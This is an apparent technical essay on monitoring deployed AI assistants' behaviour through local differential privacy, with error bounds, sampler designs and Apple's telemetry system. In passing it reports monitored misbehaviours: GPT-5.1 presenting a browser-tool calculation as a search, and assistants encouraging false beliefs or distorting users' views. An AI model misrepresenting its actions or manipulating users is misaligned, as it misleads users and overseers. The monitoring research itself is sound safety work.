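# Local differential privacy for monitoring deployed AI behaviour without collecting transcripts

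## What is monitored, and what local differential privacy promises

Local differential privacy is a way to gather statistics about people without gathering their records. Software on each person's side adds random noise to that person's data before sending it, so the collector sees only the noisy reports. A single report is weak evidence about whoever sent it, but over thousands of reports the noise largely cancels, and the collector can estimate how common something is in the whole group. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea for surveys in 1965, before it had this name, to get honest answers to embarrassing questions.

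Here the data are conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the aim is to estimate how the assistants behave in them. A regulator might want to know what share of users had an assistant encourage a false belief last week. It could collect the transcripts and have software read them, but many users would mind. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details affected how acceptable they found sharing, but whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for local differential privacy, which protects users through its procedure rather than through trust in the collector, though the survey did not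 cover adding random noise. It also leaves open whether reports with noise added are accurate enough to be useful, especially since the error grows with the number of behaviours measured at once.

### What monitoring is for

Companies test models before release, but mostly in controlled settings, and the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why measurement should continue after release. Continued measurement can help check that a system works as expected in real use, catch outputs nobody foresaw, and identify side effects in new settings. The report found wide agreement that this monitoring is needed, but very few validated methods for doing it.

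Monitoring is mostly meant to measure how often a behaviour occurs and how much that rate changes when a new model version replaces the old one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) shows how a company can use both measurements. OpenAI replayed past conversations with a newer model, predicted how often it would show each of 20 undesired behaviours, and compared the predictions with real traffic after release. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The most frequent misbehaviour was GPT-5.1 using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

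A change in the measured rate does not necessarily mean that the model has changed. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI warns that both the traffic and the measuring pipeline drift over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem at Anthropic in *Who's in Charge?*, which looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users sent as feedback, the rate of such cases rose from late 2024 to late 2025, particularly after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have shifted, and the researchers declined to attribute the rise to any version.

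Outsiders have much less information. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much they can learn from public sources alone. Its framework starts from a template question: how many harmful events occur per period among a given group of subjects exposed in a given way? It then estimates harm and exposure separately, since a rising count of incidents may only mean that more people use the product or that more journalists are looking for incidents.

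Their main case concerns American users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to measure how many of those conversations per year involve the assistant encouraging the idea or failing to discourage it. No public source had complete counts. The OECD's monitor of news reports yielded one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 after the researchers removed duplicates and general trend pieces. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, the matching entries for 2025 implied between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, nearly all of them from two entries that did not describe single events.

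So they estimated from partial sources that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the assistant responded badly in roughly 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. The number of bad responses rose while the rate fell by nearly half, which counts as "mitigating" under the framework. In the researchers' own simulation, that label had a weight of only 59%. Even this may be too high, because the fall in the rate comes entirely from figures OpenAI published about its own successive models, which the estimate extends to every other chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that monitoring harms this private requires prevalence surveys and data from the providers. Noised reports from users could add to these sources if they prove accurate enough.

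### From a conversation to a row of numbers

Transcripts must be turned into numbers before they can be averaged. In current practice a classifier does this, usually another language model with a fixed list of questions. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built 25 classifiers. One checks whether the assistant used a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie" and outputs yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers, covering matters like loneliness and dependence, run first, and each of the twenty narrower ones runs only if a related broad one comes back positive. For their analysis of the live platform, the researchers stored the labels but not the text.

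Sharma and colleagues used a small model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven criteria. Confirming a user's delusion, for example, is severe "reality distortion potential". More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a looser standard than it sounds because the scale has only four levels. The screening step also wrongly removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Any statistic computed from such labels inherits these errors, with or without privacy noise.

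A behaviour feature is a number computed from one user's conversations, such as 1 if the assistant encouraged a false belief that week and 0 if it did not. A user's features together form a feature vector, whose length is the dimension d. Averaging user features measures something different from averaging conversation labels, and the results can differ widely. In an invented group of 1,000 users, 990 have ten conversations each, none of them bad, and the other ten have 200 each, half of them bad. Then 1,000 of 11,900 conversations are bad, or 8.4%. The average over users is 1% if the feature records whether a user had any bad conversations, and 0.5% if it records the share of their conversations that were bad.

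All three figures are correct, and real usage can be about this lopsided. Phang and colleagues measured the share of each user's conversations that set off a classifier. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most hardly ever set off most of the classifiers, but a few users in the top tenth set off classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

The choice also affects privacy. If every conversation produces its own noised report, someone with 200 conversations sends 200 reports, and a collector who can link them can average out the noise. User-level privacy, which protects everything one person contributes, is easier to provide when each user sends one row per period.

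### Noise on each report, or noise on the total

Local differential privacy limits how much a report can depend on the record behind it. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, state the condition for any pair of possible records x and x′ and any set of possible reports. For a single report z it reads:

P(z | x) ≤ e^ε × P(z | x′)

The privacy parameter ε limits how much a report can reveal about the true record. At ε = 0 the report carries no information about it. At ε = 1 any given report is at most 2.72 times as likely under one true record as under another. The limit holds even if the collector knows the method, the value of ε and everyone else's data.

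Central differential privacy has the same form but applies to the published result. A trusted party or protected system holds the true records, computes a total and adds noise to it. Any published figure is then at most e^ε times as likely with one person's true record in the data as with a different record in its place. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) rightly separates the local and central versions as models of trust. For a simple count at ε = 1, the standard central method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, whether the count covers a thousand users or a million. Local noise causes much more error in the count.

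### Randomised response by hand

Randomised response, Warner's method, is the simplest method of local differential privacy. Each user's software reports the true yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability above one half, and the opposite answer otherwise. A hand calculation for ε = 1 follows.

With ε = 1, the probability of a true report is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) = 2.718/3.718, or 0.731, and the probability of a false one is 0.269. Their ratio is 2.72, which equals the permitted limit of e^ε.

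Now let p be the true share of users with the behaviour. Yes reports come from users who have it and report truly, and from users who lack it and report falsely:

share of yes reports = 0.731p + 0.269(1 − p) = 0.269 + 0.462p

The collector observes the share on the left and solves for p:

estimate of p = (observed share of yes − 0.269) / 0.462

With n users, the observed share of yes reports has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the expected share. For a rare behaviour, s is close to 0.269, so this standard error is about 0.443/√n. Dividing it by 0.462 gives the standard error of the estimate, about 0.96/√n.

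Suppose 10,000 users report and 2% of them encountered the behaviour. The collector should expect about 2,782 yes reports, nearly all of them false, and the correction brings the estimate back to 2%. Its standard error is about one percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 3.9%. With a rarer behaviour, the estimate can easily be negative. True answers from the same people would give a standard error of 0.14 points. The 10,000 noised reports are therefore as precise as about 200 true answers, which is their effective sample size.

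Comparing two model versions is harder because both estimates are noisy. With 10,000 separate users on each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, so a rise from 2% to 4% could easily be missed. With a million users on each, the standard error would fall to 0.14 points.

What the users get in return is deniability. Someone who sends a yes can truthfully point out that the software sends a false answer 27% of the time. An observer who thought it an even chance beforehand that the user had met the behaviour should now put it at 73%. An observer who started from 1% should move to 2.7%. Duchi and colleagues give the general floor: between two equally likely records, the best possible guess is wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε). They regard values of ε up to 1 as reasonable. Larger values buy accuracy quickly and use up the deniability just as fast, as the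 same arithmetic shows for other settings:

| ε | Chance that the report is true | Most that one report can multiply the odds | Standard error for a rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 1.28 | 3.99/√n |
| 1 | 73% | 2.72 | 0.96/√n |
| 2 | 88% | 7.39 | 0.43/√n |
| 4 | 98% | 54.6 | 0.14/√n |

At ε = 4 the observer who started from 1% ends up at 36%.

### Who must not see the features

All of this assumes that the collector has not already seen the true answers. For AI assistants, whether this holds depends on where the model runs and who is collecting the data.

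The assumption fits best when the model runs on the user's own device. The conversation and the classifier can both stay there, and only the noised row needs to leave. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for AI on local hardware, includes such a scheme. Software on the device sorts each query into one of K topics, reports the true topic with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise reports another topic at random. With two topics, this is the randomised response above. The pipeline never records queries or responses, and it blocks any report that would exceed a preset privacy budget. It counts topics and usage, not misconduct, but a behaviour label could replace the topic.

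However, *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (2026) argues that, for assistants inside operating systems, running a model locally determines only where the computation happens, not what derived data the system keeps or what its actions disclose. On a device, then, "not collecting transcripts" has to mean that no log, index or crash report carries the text off the device.

For a cloud assistant, "without collecting transcripts" can only mean the weaker promise that the provider will not keep the text, because its computers must process the text to answer it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that, for eligible business customers, the company does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. Some misuse shows up only across many interactions, so OpenAI was also testing a system that looks for patterns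 over time. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, which stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. Under a related arrangement in OpenAI's rules for developers, encrypted abuse-monitoring logs still contain customer content.

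None of these is local differential privacy, because a narrow signal can still be exact. If a provider computes the features on its own servers and adds noise afterwards, the noise protects users from whoever receives the reports but not from the provider. To protect users from the provider too, the features would have to be computed somewhere it cannot see, such as in the app on the user's phone, which has its own copy of the conversation, or in sealed hardware in the data centre. Even then, the guarantee covers only the report and not the text that passed through the provider's servers a moment earlier, so the user still depends on the provider's promise not to keep that text.

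An outside monitor, such as a regulator or an auditor, starts without any transcripts. Researchers in that position often ask users for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) studied 425 ChatGPT users who had already donated their chat histories and who also shared their records from Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. A language model classified the exchanges. The users consented, but the researchers still held transcripts, and only from people willing to share them. A monitor could instead ask the provider, but Rao and colleagues report that logs may contain personal data a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing.

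The regulator could literally avoid collecting transcripts, because users' devices could send it noised rows directly. The provider could instead add noise to each user's row before sending it, and these reports would also satisfy the local definition. But the provider would still have seen every true feature, and the regulator would be relying on it to compute them honestly. A provider trusted that far could add noise to the total instead, which would give the regulator a much more accurate figure. For an outside monitor, local noise is worth the lost accuracy when software on the user's side computes the features. The monitor then has to trust that software, and the classifier inside it, without seeing any conversations to check them against.

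## How the error grows with the number of features

Monitoring rarely involves just one feature. OpenAI's replay study tracked 20 undesired behaviours, and the OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use ran 25 classifiers. When each user has a row of d features, the privacy guarantee covers the whole row, so the probability of any report can differ by at most a factor of e^ε between any two rows, even two that differ in every entry. A user's software therefore cannot run randomised response on each feature at the full ε. Twenty answers at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 20, and the combined report could be about 485 million times as likely under one row as under another.

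Dividing ε equally among d features keeps the privacy guarantee but makes each estimate about d times less precise, because at small ε the standard error of randomised response with n users is about 1/(ε√n). A monitor with 100 features would therefore need roughly 10,000 times as many users to match the precision of a monitor with one. Better methods need about 100 times as many, and in the worst case no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

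### The bounds for vectors and for yes/no features

The minimax error is the error of the best possible method on the data distribution that is worst for it. Error here means the squared difference between estimate and truth, summed over the d features and averaged over repeated runs. The relevant results determine how the minimax error scales with n, d and ε, up to a constant factor.

Duchi and colleagues treat each record as a vector of length at most r, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Without privacy, the plain average of n records has a total squared error of at most r²/n. Under local privacy with ε up to 1, the minimax error is of order

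r²d / (nε²)

up to a ceiling of r², which a collector could achieve by ignoring the reports and guessing zero.

Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, cover yes/no features directly and allow any ε. For every method there is some population of users on which the total squared error is at least a constant times

d² / (n × min(ε, ε²))

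or a constant times d/n, the order of the error without privacy, if that is larger. For ε up to 1 the first expression is d²/(nε²) in total, or d/(nε²) for each feature.

The two formulas agree, although one contains d and the other d². For yes/no features, r² can be as large as d, because a row of d ones has a squared length of d. Substituting r² = d into the first formula gives the second. The same substitution changes the error without privacy from r²/n to d/n, which is 1/n per feature. In both cases, privacy multiplies the squared error by d/ε².

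The effective sample size follows directly. If m true rows would give the same error as n noised ones, then

r²/m = r²d/(nε²), so m = nε²/d

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, had already found this reduction in effective sample size for many estimation problems. Duchi and Rogers extend the result to larger ε, giving an effective sample size of n × min(ε, ε², d)/d. When ε is below 1, doubling it quadruples the effective sample size. Between 1 and d, doubling ε only doubles the effective sample size, and raising ε beyond d improves it by at most a constant factor.

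These are average errors, whereas a monitor wants some assurance about the one estimate it has. Aliakbarpour, Fallah and colleagues (2025), in *High-Probability Bounds For Heterogeneous Local Differential Privacy*, supply it. They let each user i choose a separate ε_i of up to 1. With probability at least 1 − β, their method keeps the total squared error below a constant times

r² × (d + log(1/β)) / (sum of all ε_i²)

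The paper also proves a matching lower bound. If everyone uses the same ε, the sum is nε² and the bound reduces to the earlier formula with one extra term, log(1/β), where β is the chance of failure. This term matters little for long feature lists because it is added to the number of features, d, rather than multiplied by it. Lowering the chance of failure from 10% to 0.1% raises log(1/β) from 2.3 to 6.9, so with 100 features the bound grows by less than 5%.

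### Why no method can do better

Duchi and Rogers prove their lower bound by turning estimation into guessing, with a technique called Assouad's method. Imagine that each feature occurs at a rate of either 1/2 + t or 1/2 − t, for some small t, and that a separate fair coin for each feature decides which. An estimate on the wrong side of 1/2 is off by at least t, so

total squared error ≥ t² × (expected number of features estimated on the wrong side)

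A method that estimates all the rates well must therefore pass d yes/no tests, one per coin.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Everything one user sends, over any number of questions, can carry at most about min(ε, ε²) nats of information about that user's row, or 1.44 bits at ε = 1. All n users together can therefore supply at most about n × min(ε, ε²) nats. If the d features are independent, information about one doesn't help estimate another, so the reports carry, on average, at most 1/d of this total about each feature.

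Even that overstates what the collector learns about the coins. If t is small, a user's true answer to a yes/no question is only weak evidence of whether the rate is 1/2 + t or 1/2 − t. A result known as a strong data processing inequality makes this precise: at most a fraction of order t² of the information about the answer is information about the coin. Combining these steps gives, for some constant C,

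expected number on the wrong side ≥ (d/2) × (1 − √(C × t² × n × min(ε, ε²) / d))

It remains to choose t. If t² = d/(4C × n × min(ε, ε²)), the square root equals 1/2 and at least a quarter of the d estimates fall on the wrong side on average. Each costs at least t², so the total squared error is at least

(d/4) × t² = d² / (16C × n × min(ε, ε²))

which is the bound. It requires n to be large enough for t to be small.

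The proof assumes that each user has one row of data, drawn independently from the same population. It constructs populations in which the features are independent of each other. These are the hard cases, and a real list of behaviours may sometimes allow a smaller error, for example if features occur together or nearly all the rates are zero.

The proof covers protocols with any number of rounds, in which each question may depend on all earlier reports from anyone. It also covers several weaker definitions of privacy, including one that allows a very small probability of exceeding the e^ε limit and one that restricts only the average information released. Duchi and Rogers find that these relaxations improve the error by at most a constant factor. A monitor with independent features therefore cannot avoid the factor of d by asking follow-up questions or slightly loosening the privacy guarantee.

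### Why ordinary noise is not enough

Adding independent Laplace noise to every entry is a standard way to protect a list of numbers. (The Laplace distribution resembles a bell curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails.) This method reaches the best possible order of error for a single number, but not for a row of d yes/no features, because two users could differ in all d entries and the noise must hide all the differences at once. Each entry needs noise of scale d/ε, which has a variance of 2d²/ε². Averaging over n users leaves a squared error of 2d²/(nε²) per feature, which exceeds the bound by a factor of order d, just as splitting ε does.

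Duchi and colleagues prove that the same gap arises for vectors of length at most 1, where Laplace noise gives a total error of d²/(nε²) and the optimum is d/(nε²). They also compared methods by using survey data to estimate the proportion of people who used each drug. Their optimal method had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise, with the same privacy level and amount of computation.

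### Methods that reach the bound

The better methods randomise the row as a whole. The half-sphere sampler of Duchi and colleagues works for any vector x of length at most r:

1. The software replaces x with a vector of length exactly r, pointing either the same way as x or the opposite way. It picks the probabilities so that the average is still x.
2. It flips a biased coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1).
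3. On heads it picks a random point from the half of a large sphere that faces the new vector. On tails it picks one from the other half.
4. It reports that point, and the collector averages all the reports.

A point on the facing half is e^ε times as likely as one on the other half, so the guarantee holds. For the average to come out right, the sphere needs a suitable radius. In many dimensions, a random point on the facing half is almost perpendicular to x, and on average only a fraction of about √(2/(πd)) of its length lies along x. The sphere therefore has to grow with √d. For large d its radius is about

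r × (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(πd/2)

The squared error of the average is at most the squared radius divided by n. For small ε, this is of order r²d/(nε²), which matches the bound.

Their second sampler suits yes/no features even more directly, because it reports a complete list of d yes/no answers. On heads, it picks at random among all lists that match the true row in more than half of the places. On tails, it picks among those that match in fewer than half. (With an odd number of features there are no ties.)

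Three features at ε = 1 are enough to see the benefit. There are eight possible lists: one matches the truth in all three places, three in two places, three in one, and one in none. With probability 0.731, the software picks one of the first four, and a given answer in it is then true with probability 3/4. Otherwise it picks one of the last four, where that probability is 1/4. So each answer is true with probability

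0.731 × 0.75 + 0.269 × 0.25 = 0.616

If the software gave each feature a third of ε instead, each answer would be true with probability 0.583. The margin over one half would fall from 0.116 to 0.083 and the squared error would roughly double, although the guarantee for the row would be the same.

For ε well above 1 the half-sphere sampler stops improving. Even if the coin always landed heads, the report would still be a random point on half a sphere. PrivUnit, which Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning*, replaces the half-sphere with a cap of adjustable size around the true direction. With probability p the report is a random point in the cap, and otherwise a random point outside it. If q is the fraction of the sphere outside the cap, the method satisfies ε-local privacy when

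p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) ≤ e^ε

The half-sphere sampler is the case q = 1/2. A smaller cap makes reports from inside it more informative but requires a lower p. The squared error for vectors of length 1 is of order d/(n × min(ε, ε²)), so it keeps falling as ε rises above 1.

Asi, Feldman and Talwar (2022), in *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that PrivUnit with the best p and cap size is optimal, including constants. The result covers vectors of length 1 and unbiased methods that ask each user only once. They first show that rotating the record randomly, adding noise and rotating back never increases the worst-case error, so they only need to consider methods that treat all directions alike. They can then write the search for the best method as a linear program. In its solution, every possible report has one of two probability densities, in the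 ratio e^ε, and the reports with the higher density form a cap around the true direction.

The gain at moderate ε is modest. A numerical calculation for long vectors at ε = 1 gives a best cap that covers 34% of the sphere and should contain 59% of reports. Using this cap makes the squared error about 14% lower than with the half-sphere sampler.

For yes/no features, a much simpler method reaches the bound. The software picks one of the d features at random and applies randomised response to it at the full ε. The choice of feature reveals nothing about the user because it doesn't depend on their answers. Each feature gets about n/d reports, so the squared error per feature is d times that of a single-feature survey, or of order d/(nε²) for ε up to 1. For larger ε, Duchi and Rogers use a similar scheme in a related problem, where each user answers for ⌊ε⌋ randomly chosen features (ε rounded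 down), with a privacy parameter of 1 for each.

Asking about one feature looks wasteful, since the user has answers to all of them, but at ε = 1 it beats the more elaborate methods. For long lists of yes/no features, the squared error per feature works out as follows:

| Method | Squared error per feature at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| Half-sphere sampler | about 1.84 d/n |
| PrivUnit | about 1.58 d/n |
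| One random feature per user | 0.92 d/n to 1.17 d/n, from very rare to 50% |

This is consistent with the optimality of PrivUnit, which holds when a record may point in any direction. Yes/no rows occupy only the corners of a cube, and a method can exploit that. The user's software also cannot improve on randomised response when answering its one question. *Optimal Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs in LDP* (Nam, Park and Lee, 2026) confirms that randomised response is the most informative method possible for a single yes/no record, and that any equally informative method is equivalent to it.

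The simple method is also more practical, because each device needs to compute only one feature. But no user reports on two behaviours together, so the collector cannot tell whether assistants misinform the same users they flatter.

### A million users

To see how the error grows with d, suppose n is one million, ε is 1, every behaviour on the list affects 2% of users, and each user reports one feature chosen at random.

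By the earlier calculation for randomised response at ε = 1, the standard error for a 2% behaviour is 0.97 divided by the square root of the number of reports. Each feature gets 1,000,000/d reports, so the standard error of its estimated rate is

0.97 × √(d/1,000,000)

With 100 features that is 0.97 × 0.01, or 0.97 percentage points. The next table gives the results for four list lengths, along with the standard error from splitting ε equally. The last column is the effective sample size for a behaviour with a 2% rate.

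| Features (d) | Reports per feature | Standard error, one random feature each | Standard error, ε split equally | Equivalent number of true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 21,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.31 points | 1.0 points | 2,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.97 points | 10 points | 210 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 100 points | 21 |

With ten features, a 95% interval around 2% runs from 1.4% to 2.6%, which is narrow enough to detect a doubling of the rate. With 100 features it runs from 0.1% to 3.9%, the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 users and one feature. With 1,000 it runs from −4% to 8%, and the estimate is nearly worthless. Without privacy, a million true rows would give a standard error of 0.014 points on every feature, regardless of the number of features. To keep the standard error at the first row's 0.10 points with 100 features,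 the monitor would need 100 million users.

The values in the last column are far below nε²/d, which would be 10,000 for 100 features. That formula omits constants and applies to the worst case, in which about half of users have each behaviour. True answers vary most in that case, so noise increases the error by a smaller proportion. For a behaviour that affects 50% of users, the same reports would be equivalent to about 2,100 true answers. The formula is a good guide to how accuracy falls as the list grows, but it overstates the equivalent number of true answers, especially for rare behaviours.

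With more features, a large error in at least one estimate also becomes more likely. Duchi and colleagues show that the largest error among the d estimates can include a further factor of order √log(2d). In the example with 100 features, the largest error would typically be about 2.6 points, so even if every behaviour had a true rate of exactly 2%, a monitor should expect some estimate to be near 4.6% or below zero. With 1,000 features, the largest error would typically be about 10 points. A monitor that investigates whichever behaviour appears to have risen most would often be responding to noise.

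### One question with many answers

The number of things measured matters much less if they are mutually exclusive answers to one question, such as a severity rating (none, mild, moderate or severe) or the main topic of a user's week. With K possible answers, a record has a 1 for the true answer and 0 for all the others. Its length is 1 however large K is, whereas a row of d yes/no features can have length √d. Putting r = 1 into the bound for vectors, with K entries, gives a total error of K/(nε²) and an error per answer of 1/(nε²), which does not depend on K.

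The exact minimum is now known as well. An earlier lower bound could be as small as 1/512 of the error of the best available method, which left plenty of room for a better one. Pan (2026), in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy*, closed the gap. For unbiased estimates of the shares among the n users, the smallest possible total squared error when K ≥ e^ε + 1 is

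(K − 1) × (4K e^ε − (e^ε + 1)²) / (nK (e^ε − 1)²)

Dividing by K gives the average per answer, which levels off at 4e^ε/(n(e^ε − 1)²) as K grows. With a million users and ε = 1, the square root of this average compares with the standard error for separate features as follows:

| Number of features or answers | Separate yes/no features at 2% | Exclusive answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 points | 0.17 points |
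| 100 | 0.97 points | 0.19 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.19 points |

An existing method called Subset Selection reaches the minimum. The user's software reports a random set of k answers instead of one, and any set that contains the true answer is e^ε times as likely as any set that does not. The best k is K/(e^ε + 1), rounded to a whole number, which is 27 for K = 100 and ε = 1. The true answer then appears in the set about 50% of the time and any other given answer about 27% of the time, so the collector estimates each answer's share from how far its frequency in the reports exceeds 27%. By Pan's formula, rounding k raises the squared error by at most 0.02% in this case. The reports get longer as K grows, but Pan also describes a method based on hashing that needs far fewer bits and is very nearly as accurate.

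In the proposal for local hardware described earlier, each report names a single topic, either the true one or a random other one. This is Subset Selection with k = 1, which is the best choice only when there are very few topics. With 100 topics, ε = 1 and a million users, its standard error would be about 0.59 percentage points, three times the minimum.

The standard error per answer stays the same as the list of answers grows, but the average share shrinks because the shares must add up to 100%. With 1,000 answers, the average share is 0.1%, which is smaller than the standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The method can therefore find the common answers in a long list, but it cannot measure most of the others.

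A monitor also cannot avoid the extra error from measuring several features by treating each combination of them as one answer. Ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, and the estimated share of each would have a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points. But the rate of any one feature is the sum of 512 of these shares, so its standard error would be about 3 points. Asking each user about one randomly chosen feature gives a standard error of 0.31 points.

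A monitor can ask a different question, such as which behaviour on the list was the most serious the user encountered that week, with "none" as a possible answer. With 100 behaviours, this would cut the standard error from 0.97 points to 0.19. But a user who encountered two behaviours would count for only one of them, so the estimated rate of a mild behaviour could fall just because a more serious one had become more common.

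## The case for adding noise on each user's device

Adding noise on each user's device gives accurate enough results when many users answer a few fixed questions. Supporters accept that restriction because users don't have to trust anyone with their true answers. Apple, which has run such a system since 2016, gave this as its reason for choosing local over central differential privacy. The central version requires raw data on a server, whereas with local noise, Apple's Differential Privacy Team wrote in *Learning with Privacy at Scale* (2017), "the server never sees or receives raw data".

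### Protection that does not depend on the collector

Because each user's device adds the noise before sending a report, the collector never holds the true answers. A thief who copies the collector's database, or a court that orders the company to hand it over, gets only the noised reports, so the limit on what a report can reveal applies to them too. Under central differential privacy, either might obtain the true records for as long as the trusted party held them.

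Local noise also protects past reports against a change of policy. In 2025 Apple said that, as a principle, it did not train its foundation models on users' interactions. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that in September 2026 the company began asking people who set up its Siri AI assistant to share audio and text to train those models. Apple asks for consent, and the setting covers the same kind of data as before, but the use is new. Readable text can be put to new uses in this way, whereas a noised answer about one emoji reveals no more after a policy change than before.

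The next software update, however, could reduce the noise or send the text itself, so users still have to trust whoever writes the software on their devices. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) raises the same concern about programs for running language models at home, such as LM Studio and Ollama. Supporters can reply that outsiders can inspect software on a device much more easily than a company's servers. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) reports one such inspection, which found that the privacy loss from a single report was within the usual limits but the total permitted per day was not.

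The other half of the case is scale. Suppose that 100 million users each answer one of 20 yes/no questions, chosen at random, at ε = 1. By the earlier calculation, the standard error for a behaviour that affects 2% of users is

0.97 × √(20/100,000,000) = 0.00043, or 0.04 percentage points

A classifier that missed a tenth of the cases would lower the estimate by 0.2 points, more than four times the standard error from the noise. At this scale, better classifiers would improve the results more than removing the noise would. But few organisations have software on 100 million devices. An auditor with 10,000 volunteers and the same 20 questions would get a standard error of 4.3 points.

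### The system Apple described in 2017

Apple wanted to know which emojis people used, which websites drained their batteries and which new words they typed. Google's Chrome browser already collected statistics with local noise through a system called RAPPOR, but Apple's ran on hundreds of millions of devices. Its main method, Count Mean Sketch, starts from a known list of possible answers. When a user types an emoji, the device does the following:

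1. It picks one of k hash functions at random. A hash function turns any item into a number, here between 1 and m.
2. It writes a row of m entries, with +1 in the position given by that number and −1 everywhere else.
3. It flips the sign of each entry with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) and stores the noised row for sending, along with the number of the hash function.

The rows for two different emojis differ in at most two positions. Each position can change the probability of a report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they can change it by a factor of at most e^ε, as the guarantee requires. The server adds up the rows for each hash function, corrects for the flips and for different emojis that share a number, and averages the results. Two emojis that share a number under one hash function rarely share one under another.

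For emojis, Apple set m to 1,024, k to 65,536 and ε to 4, with a list of 2,600. Its formula for the variance allows a calculation of the accuracy. The main term, per report, is

e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)² = 7.39 / 6.39² = 0.181

With a million reports, the variance of an emoji's count is therefore about 181,000 and the standard error is about 430, or 0.04% of all reports. Shared numbers increase the error slightly. The error does not depend on the length of the list, as with any question that has mutually exclusive answers. The best possible method would reduce the standard error to about 0.03%.

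A noised row for emojis takes 128 bytes. To report which websites drain batteries, from a list of 250,000 web domains, Apple used a variant that sends a single noised bit plus two numbers the server needs to read it. The device first applies a Hadamard transform, which spreads the one marked position across the whole row, so any entry picked at random carries some information about it. At ε = 4, this variant raises the main term in the variance from 0.181 to 1.08 and the standard error with a million reports to about 0.10%.

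New words are harder to count because the server has no list of them to check. Trying every string of ten letters would mean checking 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, candidates. Apple instead builds the list from the reports. Each device sends a noised version of the whole word and a noised version of a two-letter fragment joined to a number from 0 to 255, which is computed from the whole word. In Apple's example, a device might send the fragment "sp" with the number 97 for the word "Despacito". The server finds the most common fragments at each position, joins those with the same number into candidate words, and then counts the candidates using the reports on whole words.

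Apple collected typed words with noise added on each device, and found "bruh", "Moana" and, less predictably, "lov" and "th". It traced the fragments to people tapping the wrong suggestion above the keyboard, which added a space in the middle of the word they were typing. So a system that adds local noise can still reveal a fault that nobody had listed in advance. But this fault was very common and showed up in short strings, whereas bad advice from an AI assistant can be worded in any number of ways.

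Apple's system collects data only from users who opt in. Devices send a random sample of their noised records once a day, without device identifiers or the times of the events. The server then discards the IP addresses, shuffles the records and separates emoji records from website records. Apple limits how many records a device sends per day, and users can view the records in their settings.

Odoh (2025), in *An Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Telemetry Scheme*, objects that users have to trust that internet addresses are deleted, since outsiders can hardly audit this. Odoh proposes sending reports through a relay with the Oblivious HTTP protocol. The relay forwards each report to the collector without the sender's address, and only the collector can read the report. This works as long as the relay and the collector do not pool their information. Without the relay, each report still has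 its ε guarantee, but a dishonest collector could link several reports from one person.

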